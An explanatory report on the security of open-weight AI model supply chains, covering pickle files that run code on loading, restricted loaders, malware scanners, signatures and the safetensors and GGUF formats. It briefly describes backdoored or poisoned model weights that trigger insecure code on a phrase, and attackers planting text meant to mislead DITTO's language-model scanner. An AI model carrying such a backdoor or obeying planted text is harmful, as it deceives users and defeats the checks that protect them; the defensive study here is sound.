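# Security of open-source AI supply chains: model file formats, signed patches and shared defence against AI-assisted attacks

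## How an open AI model reaches the machine that runs it

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer publishes the weights, the numbers learned in training, so that anyone can download the model and run it on their own machine. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and sells access over the internet, so a customer's machine only sends questions and receives answers. Someone who runs an open-weight model needs very large files and a good deal of software, most of it made by people they have never met.

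Those files and programs, together with the accounts, build systems and websites they pass through, form the model's supply chain. A program can normally do whatever the person who started it can do on that machine, including reading private files and sending them elsewhere. An attacker who controls one part of the supply chain can therefore attempt arbitrary code execution, which means making the victim's machine run code of the attacker's choice. The attacker can also change how the model behaves without attacking the machine. Defenders use file formats that cannot carry code, digital signatures that show where a file came from, and alliances that find and fix flaws together.

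Developers usually distribute open models through a model hub, a site that stores them for download. The best known is Hugging Face, which the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to buy in September 2026 for about $12.9 billion. Nvidia's chief executive, Huang (2026), reports in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* that the hub holds more than 3 million models, that more than 18 million people share work there and that more than 200,000 companies use it.

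### From training to a running program

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 this way in late July 2026. Leung (2026), in *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3*, called it the world's largest open-weight model, with 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights.

To train a model, a developer collects data and writes code that runs a long calculation on many processors, often using PyTorch, an open-source framework for such calculations. The developer then has to write the finished weights from the training machines' memory to files. This step is serialization, and rebuilding the object in memory from the file is deserialization. Some file formats hold only numbers and descriptions, but pickle, Python's general serialization format, also holds instructions that Python carries out when it loads the file.

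The developer uploads the files to a repository on the hub, a folder that keeps a history of every change. A listing on Hugging Face of one copy of Kimi K3 shows 118 files and a total of 1.56 terabytes. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-20b* is far smaller, with three main weight files that come to about 13.8 gigabytes. A repository of this kind typically holds:

- the weights, which take up nearly all the space (Kimi K3's come in 96 numbered parts, most of them about 17 gigabytes);
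- a configuration file, a few kilobytes of text with facts such as the number of layers and the size of the vocabulary;
- a tokenizer, the table and rules for cutting text into the numbered pieces on which the model works;
- often a chat template, which arranges a conversation into the form the model met in training;
- sometimes Python code. The top level of the gpt-oss-20b repository has none, while the copy of Kimi K3 has at least five Python files, some of them for preparing images.

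Few users fetch all this by hand. Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading models, can do it with one line of Python. According to *Loading models*, a page of the library's documentation, the function from_pretrained downloads the configuration and the weights, builds a model of the right shape filled with random numbers, and then replaces those numbers with the downloaded weights. Where a repository offers safetensors, a format that holds no executable code, the function loads that instead of pickle.

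The code that defines a model's layers is normally part of the Transformers library. If the library does not include a model's design, that code has to come from the model's own repository, and the user must agree to run it by switching on the `trust_remote_code` option. The usage instructions for Moonshot AI's official Kimi K3 repository switch it on, so a user who copies them runs Moonshot's Python code as well as loading the model's weights.

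The last step is inference, the use of the model. An inference program takes the user's text, passes it through the model and returns the result. Two common choices are vLLM, which serves many users at once, and llama.cpp, which runs models on ordinary computers.

Before any of this works, the user must install PyTorch and Transformers, or vLLM, or llama.cpp. Most of these need other packages, called dependencies, in order to run. For example, a small program for summarising documents might need Transformers, which needs a package for connecting to the hub, which needs a package for making web requests. A user who installs that program relies on four pieces of software, each with its own maintainers, the people responsible for an open-source project. Installing vLLM brings in dozens of dependencies.

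### Where an attacker can enter

In *Machine learning models have a supply chain problem*, Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025) adapted a standard map of attacks on ordinary software for models. Training replaces the build, and the hub replaces the site that distributes packages. The map has eight points of attack, from an unauthorised change to the source code to a user picking up a compromised model. They argued that researchers had studied poisoned training data at length but had paid much less attention to the other points of attack.

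A compromised dependency can expose both the developer and the user of a model, since they install many of the same packages. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) cites a 2022 incident in which a compromised PyTorch dependency allowed the theft of SSH keys, which are files used to log in to other machines.

The build pipeline is the automated system that turns source code into a released package. An attacker inside it can add code that appears nowhere in the public source, so a reviewer who reads the source won't find it. Users have little chance of noticing a bad release from a real project. In 2024, people installed a published AI library and unknowingly installed cryptocurrency-mining malware with it, according to *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, guidance that New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC)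 published in March 2026 with agencies of seven other countries.

A publisher uploads models through an account on the hub. Anyone with its password or an access token (a string of characters that programs use in place of a password) can upload under the publisher's name. An attacker who has neither can open an account with a similar name and pass off a malicious repository as a popular model.

The uploaded file may carry the attack, as hostile instructions in a pickle file or as a backdoor, a hidden trigger in the weights that makes the model misbehave. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* describes an attacker who instead takes a good model, leaves its weights unchanged, alters the code and description around them, and uploads the bundle again. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) adds that an attacker can also hide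 a change in the tokenizer or in an adapter, which is a small file of extra weights that adjusts a model's behaviour without changing the original weights.

A break-in at a hub could affect many users at once. Intruders got into part of Hugging Face's production systems in July 2026, though the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with public models. Hubs also differ in what they check. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) found that Hugging Face scans every upload for malware and uses two outside scanning services for models, while Kaggle, another hub, documents no such scan. PyTorch Hub fetches each model's setup script from the publisher's repository on GitHub, a site for sharing source code, and stores no models itself.

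The remaining way in is a vulnerability, a mistake in a program that an attacker can exploit. Suppose a loader unpacks an archive and saves each file under the name the archive gives it, because the programmer forgot to check the names. A file named "../../startup.sh" would land two folders higher up, perhaps where the computer looks for programs to run when it starts. A patch is a change to the program that repairs such a mistake, and it protects only the machines on which someone installs it. Here, the patch would be a line or two of code that rejects any name leading out of the folder.

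Flaws of this kind appear even in software whose makers stress security. Digregorio and colleagues examined model-loading tools advertised as secure and found six undisclosed vulnerabilities, each of which let an attacker run arbitrary code. They included the first CVEs (entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities) for the "safe mode" of Keras, a popular framework.

### Hashes, keys and signatures

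A cryptographic hash function lets a user check that a downloaded weight file matches the original. It turns a file of any length into a string of fixed length, called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and for a sound function nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. With SHA-256, for example, the word "hello" gives a hash that begins 2cf24dba, and "Hello" gives one that begins 185f8db3. Both hashes are 64 characters long, as is the hash of a 17-gigabyte weight file. If the developer publishes the hash of the original file, the user can compute the hash of the downloaded copy and see whether the two match.

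When a model file does not match its published hash, the mismatch alone is not enough to tell a user why. *BadNets* (2017), an early paper on backdoors in neural networks, examined a model whose owner had shared it online with a hash and later updated the hash once. The file matched neither the old hash nor the new one. The researchers guessed that the owner had changed the model and forgotten to change the hash, but a user who saw only the mismatch could not have ruled out an attack. A worse weakness is that an attacker who can replace a file on a web page can often replace the hash beside it.

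The paper already recommended that repositories require digital signatures for models. A signer has two matching keys, keeps one private and publishes the other. RSA, one of the oldest schemes, can be illustrated with small numbers. Suppose the public key is the pair 33 and 3, the private key is 7, and the file's hash is 4. The signer computes 4⁷ = 16,384, divides by 33 and uses the remainder, 16, as the signature. Anyone with the public key can check it by computing 16³ = 4,096 and dividing by 33, which leaves a remainder of 4, the same as the hash. If somebody alters the file and its hash becomes 5, the check fails, and the attacker needs the private key to produce a signature that would pass.

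An attacker could work out the 7 in this toy case because 33 is easy to factor into 3 and 11. Modern RSA keys use numbers of more than six hundred digits, and nobody has published a practical way to factor those. Software signing tools also start from the hash. Sigstore, a framework for signing software, computes a short hash of the content and signs it, as *Sentry* (2025) explains.

A valid signature shows that someone with a particular private key signed exactly this file, but New Zealand's NCSC warns that hashes and signatures check data only against its source and do not reveal changes made before publication. For models with their own Python code, Hugging Face recommends loading one fixed version, identified by a hash. This protects the user from later changes to the repository, but it likewise does not remove any hostile code already in the chosen version.

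### Three separate questions

A careful user would want to know whether a file is safe to load, whether it comes from the party it names, and whether the model behaves well once it runs. The word "trusted" tends to obscure which of these is meant. Suppose three versions of Heron, an invented model from an invented company called Lakeside, are in circulation.

| Version of Heron | Safe to load? | From Lakeside? | Behaves well? |
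|---|---|---|---|
| An intruder in Lakeside's build pipeline adds hostile instructions to a pickle file that also holds sound weights, and Lakeside signs the file without noticing | No | Yes | Yes |
| A stranger copies the sound weights into a data-only file and uploads it under Lakeside's name | Yes | No | Yes |
| Lakeside trains on poisoned data, so that Heron writes insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears, and releases it as a signed, data-only file | Yes | Yes | No |

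Together, the three versions show that a yes to one question doesn't imply a yes to any other. They also need different remedies. A data-only format would have kept the instructions out of the first version, and a signature check would have exposed the second. Neither helps with the third, because the fault is in what the weights do. Testing might find it, but a tester who never types the phrase will pass the model.

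Many developers appear not to check any of these things in their code. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, searched GitHub for the names of 16,977 Hugging Face models that a public security database had flagged. They found 3,757 of them, or 22.1 percent, in more than 5,000 repositories. One flagged model, a text classifier with over 655,000 downloads, appeared in 449 repositories, and other people had trained 24 further models from it. They also looked for recurring patterns in 1,156 Python files that used flagged models. None of the patterns included checking a model's origin or cleaning the model, and developers frequently switched protections off or relied on permissive defaults.

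These numbers are uncertain because a scanner can be wrong about a file, and a model's name in source code does not prove that anyone ran the program. A company may also vet models before its programmers see them, which a search of public code would miss. Without such vetting, the user's safety depends on the loading library's defaults and the file's format.

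## Pickle files and why loading one can run code

Library defaults matter most for pickle, because a pickle file is a short program. Python runs it with a built-in interpreter, which *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls the Pickle Machine. The interpreter reads the file's instructions in order and returns the object it has built.

### The pickle machine, step by step

The machine keeps its work on a stack, a pile of objects to which it adds at the top and from which it takes at the top. Each instruction, or opcode, is one byte long, and some opcodes need a name or a number after them. Most do routine work, such as putting a number or an empty list on the stack. Qin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DITTO*, single out the opcodes that import, call or alter objects as the ones that matter for security. The main ones are:

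- GLOBAL, which imports. It reads two names from the file, a module and something inside that module (usually a function or a class), and puts the function or class itself on the stack.
- REDUCE, which calls. It takes a function and its arguments off the stack, runs the function and puts the result back.
- SETITEM and BUILD, which alter. SETITEM stores a value in a dictionary, a table of names and values. BUILD restores an object's internal state, in some cases by running a method that belongs to the object.

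Here is a complete 26-byte pickle file that prints a word. Each `\n` stands for one line break, and `\x85` stands for one unprintable byte.

`cbuiltins\nprint\nVhello\n\x85R.`

| Bytes | Opcode | What the machine does | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| `cbuiltins\nprint\n` | GLOBAL | Imports `print` from Python's module `builtins` | the function `print` |
| `Vhello\n` | UNICODE | Adds a piece of text | `print`, "hello" |
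| `\x85` | TUPLE1 | Wraps the text in a tuple, the form in which REDUCE expects arguments | `print`, ("hello",) |
| `R` | REDUCE | Calls `print` with that argument and adds the result | None |
| `.` | STOP | Ends the program and hands back the top object | empty |

The fourth step prints the word on the screen. `print` returns None, Python's placeholder for "nothing", so the user receives None instead of a model. The machine does not restrict which functions a file may import, so the same five steps could run an operating system command if the first step contained a different pair of names and the second a different text.

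In a real attack, the malicious file would usually also contain a model. Casey, Damian and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions*, print the instructions of a harmless model file beside those of a tampered copy. The copy starts with a command to delete every file on the machine, followed by the instructions that rebuild the model. An attacker who wanted to stay hidden could copy the user's passwords instead and still deliver a working model. Warnings about loading other people's pickle files go back to 2011, according to Kellas and colleagues.

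### Why honest models need the same instructions

Suppose a developer uses PyTorch to save a dictionary with one entry, "layer1.weight", which holds a tensor (a grid of numbers) with two rows and three columns. According to PyTorch's *Serialization semantics*, `torch.save` writes a ZIP archive that stores the six numbers as raw bytes in one file and the pickle program in another, `data.pkl`.

That program must turn six numbers back into a tensor. It imports a PyTorch function called `_rebuild_tensor_v2` with GLOBAL, puts the location of the numbers and the tensor's shape on the stack, and calls the function with REDUCE. Then it stores the result under "layer1.weight" with SETITEM. Apart from the SETITEM step and the longer list of arguments, this legitimate file works the same way as the `print` file. If Python removed GLOBAL and REDUCE from the pickle machine, pickle could still save numbers,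 text and lists, but it could no longer rebuild a tensor or any other object whose class comes from a library.

Programmers can also choose which function the machine will call. A Python class may have a method named `__reduce__` that returns a function and its arguments, and pickle writes both into the file. Kellas and colleagues give the example of a tensor class that returns a function for reading weights and the name of the file that holds them. This helps with objects that are awkward to store directly, but Python does not require the chosen function to have anything to do with loading.

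### How many models still use pickle

Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories that were created between July 2025 and June 2026 and had more than 1,000 downloads a month. They found 9,544 pickle-based model files in 929 of the repositories, or 9.3 percent. The publishers included OpenAI, Nvidia and IBM, and the most popular of these models, from OpenAI, had 7.2 million downloads a month.

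Kellas and colleagues found a much higher share a year earlier. They measured popular repositories ten times over about two years, again with a threshold of 1,000 monthly downloads. In the last measurement, in March 2025, 44.9 percent of 16,661 repositories contained pickle models. Repositories with pickle models and no alternative had more than 400 million downloads a month.

Kellas and colleagues counted repositories of every age, while Qin and colleagues looked only at new ones, so the difference between 45 and 9 percent should not be read as a fall over time. The earlier count also relied on file extensions, which are an imperfect guide. Of the 10,125 files with suspicious extensions that Qin and colleagues collected, 580 did not need pickle. The most likely explanation for the difference is that most publishers of new, popular models have moved to other formats, while many older pickle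 files remain online.

Download counts are a poor measure of how often people load pickle files. In the earlier study, repositories that offer both pickle and safetensors accounted for 1.7 billion monthly downloads, and Transformers loads the safetensors version from those repositories.

Pickle is also used for files that accompany a model. Kellas and colleagues found adapted versions of Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 that came with an extra pickle file of training settings, although the original developers had released all three models in safetensors. Users don't need that file to run the model, but they could still open it.

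### Loaders that permit only listed functions

A restricted loader allows only the operations on a permitted list. PyTorch has included one since late 2022, as the `weights_only=True` option of its loading function, `torch.load`. It uses a rewritten pickle machine that cannot import new modules and can call only a short list of functions and classes, most of them needed to rebuild tensors. The 26-byte file above would fail at its first instruction, because `print` is not on the list.

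For about two years, programmers had to turn the option on themselves. PyTorch began warning in version 2.4 that this would change, and turned the option on by default in version 2.6. *BC-Breaking Change*, mikaylagawarecki's announcement on the project's developer forum, cited a recent case at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. An intern there had attacked the training of models on a large cluster, partly by planting code in checkpoints, the files in which developers save a model during training. Loading only files from inside the company would not have helped, because the malicious file came from a colleague.

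In its release notes, PyTorch called the new default a security improvement that breaks compatibility with older code. Plain dictionaries of weights still load. Files that hold a whole model object, which PyTorch had long advised against, now fail to load unless the user switches the protection off. Some other objects load only after the user adds their classes to the list of allowed classes.

The restricted loader has had serious flaws of its own. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), an entry in a database of vulnerabilities in open-source software, describes how a model file could run commands in PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier even with `weights_only=True`. OSV rates its severity 9.3 out of 10. OSV's *PyTorch* reproduces the finder's advisory, which points out that PyTorch's documentation had treated the option as safe, so careful users had turned it on to protect themselves. Version 2.6 fixed the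 flaw and introduced the new default, but users who had followed the advice on an older version were still exposed until they upgraded.

Another flaw became public in January 2026. A crafted file could corrupt memory during weights-only loading and might then run the attacker's code, according to *CVE-2026-24747* (2026) in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD). Version 2.10.0 fixes the flaw.

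PyTorch's current documentation for *torch.load* lists weights-only loading as the default but still warns, "Never load data from an untrusted source." *Serialization semantics* adds that the option gives no protection against files that crash or stall the program, and that memory corruption remains possible. The warning still applies because the option only limits which functions a file can call. It cannot rule out mistakes in the loader or in the functions it permits.

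#### When an honest file does not fit the list

A short list also blocks legitimate files. Kellas and colleagues compared the functions in each model from 1,426 of the most downloaded pickle-only repositories with PyTorch's default list. In 219 repositories (15.4 percent), at least one model needed something the list did not permit. Those repositories had 79.6 million downloads in a month.

When PyTorch refuses such a file, its error message gives the user the option to turn off the protection, with a warning that this may allow arbitrary code execution, or to add the missing function to the list if they trust it. Either way, someone who wanted to load a model has to judge whether to trust Python code. Digregorio and colleagues found that most frameworks and hubs dealt with the risks only in part, often by passing the responsibility to the user.

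Some libraries turn off weights-only loading for their users. Flair, a library for analysing text, does this inside its own loading function because its models need functions outside the allowed list. One of those models, which finds names in English text, has had more than a million downloads. A user who follows the model's instructions gets unrestricted pickle loading without having chosen it.

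#### A separate list for each library

Kellas and colleagues built PickleBall to fit the list of permitted functions and classes to the model. They reasoned that a flair model should need only the functions and classes that flair uses to build its models, and that a program can work these out from flair's source code before anyone opens an untrusted file. PickleBall starts with the class of object that the library's loading function returns. If that class has a `__reduce__` method, PickleBall permits the function that the method returns and examines the types of that function's arguments. Otherwise, it permits the class itself and examines its subclasses and the types of its parts. It stops when it has no classes left to examine.

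The result is a list of names a file may import and another of names it may call. In the tests, the import lists ran from 767 to 1,816 names and the call lists from 61 to 64, so a file could call only a small fraction of what it could import.

When a model file contains a forbidden import, PickleBall puts an empty stand-in on the stack and raises an error only if something later tries to use the stand-in. This helps because model files often contain leftovers from training, such as the paths of output files, that aren't needed to run the model.

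In a test on 252 benign models from 16 libraries and 84 malicious models, PickleBall and PyTorch's weights-only loading both stopped all the malicious ones. PickleBall failed to load 51 of the benign models (20.2 percent), while weights-only loading failed to load 95.

Results differed sharply between libraries. Weights-only loading worked for every model from twelve of the libraries and for none from the other four, which were flair, the audio library PyAnnote and two versions of YOLO, a family of models that recognise objects in images. PickleBall loaded 17 of the 18 flair models and 10 of the 14 from PyAnnote, but only 19 of the 63 YOLO models. YOLO accounted for 44 of PickleBall's 51 failures because the class names didn't match. PickleBall's list might contain `yolov5.models.common.Conv`, for example, while the model file called the same class `models.common.Conv`.

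Making a list took a median of 14 seconds per library, and using it slowed loading by a median of 1.75 percent. The researchers had to edit the source code of five libraries before their program could analyse it. An attacker could still do harm with permitted functions alone, by calling them in an unexpected order or with unexpected arguments, but Kellas and colleagues knew of no such attack on PickleBall or on weights-only loading.

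### Scanners and their false alarms

A model scanner reads a file and reports anything that looks dangerous before the user's ordinary software loads it. It doesn't change how the file is loaded, so it never prevents a library from working, but somebody has to decide what to do about each alarm. ModelScan, from the security company Protect AI, raises an alarm when a file imports a function on its denylist. Fickling, from the security firm Trail of Bits, raises an alarm at any import that is not on its allowlist. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, uses both kinds of list.

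Malicious files have got past scanners because no list of dangerous functions is complete and because a scanner and a loader can read the same file differently. In tests by Kellas and colleagues, ModelScan missed 9 of 84 malicious models and raised false alarms on 16 of 252 benign ones. ModelTracer, a research tool that loads a file and monitors its effects on the system, raised no false alarms but missed 40 of the malicious models.

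False alarms arise because the same function can serve good and bad purposes. For example, `getattr` fetches a part of an object by name. A typical YOLO file uses it harmlessly to fetch the part of the model that detects objects, but an attacker could use it to reach a dangerous function. Hugging Face labels `getattr` unsafe, but *Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024) found 3,775 uses of it in pickle models on the site and identified none as malicious.

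Qin and colleagues checked how accurate Hugging Face's own labels were. Of the pickle files they had collected, 8,859 had a scan result, with 5,840 labelled "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". They read the instructions in all 21 "unsafe" files and found nothing malicious. Most were YOLO models that used `getattr` in the ordinary way.

The "unsafe" label was wrong every time in this sample, but the sample contained only repositories with more than 1,000 downloads a month. The label may be right for some less popular uploads, since a malicious file may never reach that many downloads. Still, a user who sees "caution" on a third of all pickle files will soon stop paying attention to it.

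#### Judging a function by how the file uses it

Qin and colleagues designed their scanner, DITTO, to look at what a file does with the functions it imports. DITTO lets the real loading library find the pickle program inside the model file, so it examines the same instructions the user's machine would run. It takes over before the program starts and works through the instructions with its own pickle machine. Routine steps run as usual, but whenever the file tries to import, call or alter something that is not on PyTorch's weights-only list, DITTO puts a placeholder on the stack and records what the file does with it.

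The full record can run to thousands of steps, so DITTO keeps only those connected to a suspicious object. It passes these to a language model, by default DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and asks it whether the steps rebuild a model or do something else. In one malicious file, DITTO reduced 258 steps to two. The file imported `eval`, a function that runs a piece of text as Python code, and then called it on text the attacker supplied.

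The test set held 959 benign and 92 malicious models. The two error rates below cover only the files each scanner managed to read.

| Scanner | Files it could read | Benign files flagged | Malicious files missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% |
| PickleScan | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% |
| DITTO | 100% | 0.7% | 0% |

In an earlier test on 706 benign files, PickleScan raised false alarms on 177, or 25.1 percent. Fickling's result follows from its default list, which permits only a few of Python's basic types, while nearly every real model needs something from a machine-learning library.

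DITTO's figures are averages over three runs, and they depend on the language model it uses. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, DITTO made no mistakes. With GPT-4.1 nano, it missed 24 of the 92 malicious files. The researchers describe the missed files as demonstrations that do no real damage, such as printing a message through a system command, so whether they count as malicious depends partly on the definition.

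In 7 of the 20 false alarms from the three runs, the language model produced a correct explanation of why the file was harmless but still labelled it malicious. In the other 13, the recorded steps contained too little information for the model to classify the file correctly.

DITTO is likely to do somewhat worse in ordinary use. Its developers also assembled the test set, and they made nine of the malicious files themselves, partly to expose weaknesses in the other scanners. An attacker who knows that a language model will read the file can also include text meant to mislead it. The one attempt the researchers report failed, but they accept that a more sophisticated one might succeed. DITTO is also slower, taking about four seconds per file, while the other scanners take a quarter of a second or less.

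### Why most alarms are false

Malicious models made up 9 percent of that test set, but they are far rarer on a real hub. Zhao and colleagues ran their scanner, MalHug, for more than three months on a copy of Hugging Face at the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group. By July 2024 it had scanned 705,991 models and found 91 malicious ones, or about 13 in every 100,000. Of these, 76 used pickle or a closely related format. One account had uploaded ten of the malicious models, which were labelled as being for research but connected to real outside servers whose operators could then run commands on the user's machine.

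Suppose a company scans 100,000 models, of which 13 are malicious, and the scanner catches all 13. With a false-alarm rate of 0.7 percent, the scanner also flags about 700 of the 99,987 harmless models, compared with about 25,100 at a rate of 25.1 percent.

| | At 0.7% | At 25.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious models flagged | 13 | 13 |
| Harmless models flagged | about 700 | about 25,100 |
| Alarms that are real | 1 in 55 | 1 in 1,900 |
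| Time to check them all, at five minutes each | 59 hours | 2,090 hours |

One person could check the better scanner's alarms in about a week and a half. Checking the other scanner's alarms would take that person more than a year, with about 1,900 harmless files for every malicious one. After a few hundred harmless files, many people would start approving files without reading them.

The most doubtful of the calculation's assumptions is that a false-alarm rate from a test applies to a whole hub. The 706 files behind the 25.1 percent were not a random sample, because they included only files for which Hugging Face had no scan result and the 21 it had marked "unsafe". PickleScan flagged all 21, as expected, and without them its rate drops to about 23 percent. The result also depends on what counts as an alarm. Hugging Face marked as "unsafe" only 0.2 percent of the pickle files it had scanned,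 so a company that ignored "caution" would have much less to check.

The figure of 13 in 100,000 could be too high or too low. MalHug may have missed some malicious models, and some of the 91 were researchers' harmless demonstrations. The count is from 2024 and covers every repository, including empty ones and those without pickle files. Among the roughly 363,000 models in pickle formats, 76 were malicious, or 21 in 100,000. At that rate, about 1 alarm in 34 would be real, assuming the lower false-alarm rate. Even if malicious models were ten times as common as the original figure, at 130 in 100,000, more than four out of five alarms would be false.

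PyTorch's security policy, *SECURITY.md*, recommends running models from unknown developers in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach. It also recommends choosing the file format carefully, and describes safetensors as the safest option but the most limited in what it can store.

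## Data-only formats, safetensors and GGUF

A data-only format is a file format whose contents cannot control what the loader does. Given any file, a correct loader either returns numbers and descriptions or rejects the file. A pickle file, by contrast, names functions that Python will call. The definition refers to the loader because bytes on a disk do nothing until a program reads them. If someone wrote a harmful command into a data-only file as a tensor's name, a correct loader would return the name as text without running the command.

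Safetensors and GGUF are the two most widely used data-only formats for open models. A programming mistake in a loader may make it do things its developers never intended, and in 2025 and 2026 researchers found several such mistakes in programs that read GGUF.

### A safetensors file, byte by byte

The first 8 bytes of a safetensors file give the length of the header. The header comes next, written in JSON, a common text format for structured data. For each tensor, it lists the name, the type of number, the shape, and where the tensor's bytes begin and end, counted from the end of the header. The rest of the file contains the tensors' numbers, one tensor after another with no gaps.

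Take a model with a single tensor called "w", a grid of two rows and three columns of 32-bit numbers. Each number takes 4 bytes, so the data take 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 bytes. The header has 57 characters:

`{"w":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[2,3],"data_offsets":[0,24]}}`

The library adds spaces until the header's length is a multiple of 8, which here makes 64. The whole file is 96 bytes long.

| Bytes | Content |
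|---|---|
| 0–7 | The number 64, the length of the header |
| 8–64 | The header text |
| 65–71 | Seven spaces |
| 72–95 | The six numbers, 4 bytes each |

Before it returns any tensor, the loader compares these figures with one another. According to *safetensors/tensor.rs* on docs.rs, the library's published source code, it refuses a file unless:

1. the stated header length is at most 100,000,000 bytes;
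2. the file is long enough to contain a header of that length;
3. the header is valid text and valid JSON, with the expected fields;
4. the first tensor begins at position 0, and each later one begins exactly where the previous one ended;
5. each tensor's shape and number type give the same size as its two positions (here 6 numbers of 32 bits make 24 bytes, and 24 − 0 = 24);
6. the last tensor ends exactly where the file ends (8 + 64 + 24 = 96).

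Suppose an attacker changes the shape to [2,3000], hoping a program will read far past the 24 bytes. The shape now implies 24,000 bytes, so the fifth check fails. If the attacker also changes the end position to 24,000, the fifth check passes but the sixth fails, because the file would have to be 24,072 bytes long. Adding the missing bytes would only produce a larger valid file.

### Why it loads quickly

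Because the header gives every tensor's position, a program can read the header and then load only the tensors it needs. This is called lazy loading, and it helps when a large model is split across several processors, since each can load only its own part.

Zero-copy loading also saves time. A loader ordinarily reads the file into one area of memory and then copies the numbers into the tensors. A safetensors file stores the numbers in the form the processor uses, so the program can ask the operating system to map part of the file into memory and use the numbers in place. If the model runs on a graphics processor, the program still has to copy the numbers to that processor's memory.

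EleutherAI's 2023 announcement, *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*, reported that the format made loading around 100 times faster on an ordinary processor. EleutherAI, a research group, was one of the format's backers, but users also noticed the difference. In a discussion collected by Casey and colleagues, one developer said the format was more about faster loading than about security.

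### From a company project to a shared standard

Hugging Face released safetensors in September 2022. In *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026), the company says it wanted a way to share weights that could not run code. It had considered the risk of pickle acceptable while machine learning was a young field, but changed its view when sharing models became central to the field.

#### The audit of 2023

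Hugging Face, EleutherAI and the image-model company Stability AI hired the security firm Trail of Bits to audit the safetensors library. Two consultants spent a week on the code in March 2023. *EleutherAI, Hugging Face Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023) lists ten findings, none of high severity.

At the time, the library did not make the sixth check in the list above, so an attacker could append a second file to a valid one. This would create a polyglot, a file that is valid in two formats. One program might load it as a harmless safetensors model and another as a backdoored Keras model. To illustrate the problem, the auditors made their own report a polyglot that opens as a PDF and also unzips into four example files.

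The safetensors header is also ambiguous when the same name appears twice, because JSON's rules do not specify how to handle duplicates. Hugging Face's library rejects such a file, Python's built-in JSON reader keeps the last entry, and a popular Go reader keeps the first. Two programs could therefore load different weights from the same file without either reporting an error.

By late April 2023, Hugging Face had resolved nine of the ten findings. It left the tenth, which concerned empty tensors, because PyTorch produces them. The auditors had also recommended starting each file with a fixed marker and a version number, and eventually replacing JSON, but safetensors files still begin with the header length and still use JSON. The written rules on docs.rs require the header to begin with a curly bracket, but that check is commented out in the loader's source. A program that enforces the rule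 could therefore reject a file that the main library accepts.

One finding was that a script for converting PyTorch files to safetensors loaded the original file with unrestricted pickle, so a malicious model could attack the machine converting it. The auditors did not know whether Hugging Face ran the script on its own servers, and left the severity undetermined. Hugging Face added a warning and a confirmation step. According to Casey and colleagues, researchers at the security firm HiddenLayer described in February 2024 how an attacker could hijack Hugging Face's online conversion service through the same kind of unrestricted loading. EleutherAI's announcement had reported no critical flaw leading to arbitrary code execution. That was a fair description of the library, but converting a model to safetensors still required opening the unsafe file.

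#### What developers did

Casey and colleagues followed 1,032 Hugging Face repositories that were older than safetensors and still active in 2024. They found 418 changes that added safetensors files, and in 95.7 percent of these the owner had accepted a file from Hugging Face's conversion tool. Of the repositories that converted, 98.7 percent kept the old PyTorch files, so a program that doesn't look for safetensors first can still load pickle from them.

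The conversion tool makes a safetensors copy of a model and proposes it to the repository's owner. The researchers traced its proposals in 35,094 repositories. Owners had accepted 13.9 percent and left 83.5 percent open. The acceptance rate rose, however, from 12.7 percent in 2023 to 30.6 percent in 2024.

An open proposal is not necessarily a rejection. Anyone can request a conversion of any public model, so many owners received a proposal they had not asked for, and some may never have looked at it. Only 27 proposals had two or more comments from human developers. In those, owners mostly wanted to check that the converted model still worked, and some reported files that were corrupted, failed to load or gave worse results. Elsewhere, developers also described models that behaved differently after conversion. Changing the file format should not change a model's behaviour, but given these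 reports, a publisher with a working pickle file had some reason to leave it alone.

#### Governance since April 2026

Hugging Face handed safetensors to the PyTorch Foundation, part of the non-profit Linux Foundation, on April 8, 2026. The Linux Foundation now holds the trademark and the code repository, so Hugging Face no longer owned them when Nvidia agreed to buy the company five months later. Two Hugging Face employees still lead the project day to day. In *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project* (2026), the Linux Foundation's Matt White described safetensors as a de facto standard for distributing open-weight models.

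Hugging Face is also working with the PyTorch team so that PyTorch may use safetensors to save models. At present `torch.save` writes pickle, and developers have to choose safetensors separately. Changing that function could reach people who have never thought about file formats, including those who save checkpoints during training and never publish them. Safetensors could not replace pickle completely, because some programs save whole Python objects, which safetensors cannot store.

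### GGUF and its metadata

The llama.cpp project introduced GGUF in August 2023, according to the entry *GGML Universal File (GGUF)* in PRONOM, the UK National Archives' register of file formats. The project's developers wanted a single file that contained everything needed to run a model and that a short program in any language could read without extra libraries. A safetensors model, by contrast, normally comes with separate configuration and tokenizer files.

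The format's specification, *gguf.md* in Debian's copy, sets out the parts in this order:

- 24 fixed bytes, with the letters "GGUF", the format's version, the number of tensors and the number of metadata entries;
- the metadata entries, each with a name, a code for the type of value, and the value;
- a description of each tensor, with its name, dimensions, number type and starting position;
- padding, followed by the numbers themselves.

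For example, one entry might give `general.architecture` the value `llama`. This entry takes 45 bytes: 8 for the length of the name, 20 for the name, 4 for the type code, 8 for the length of the value and 5 for the value. Other entries hold the number of layers, the length of text the model can handle, the licence and the whole vocabulary.

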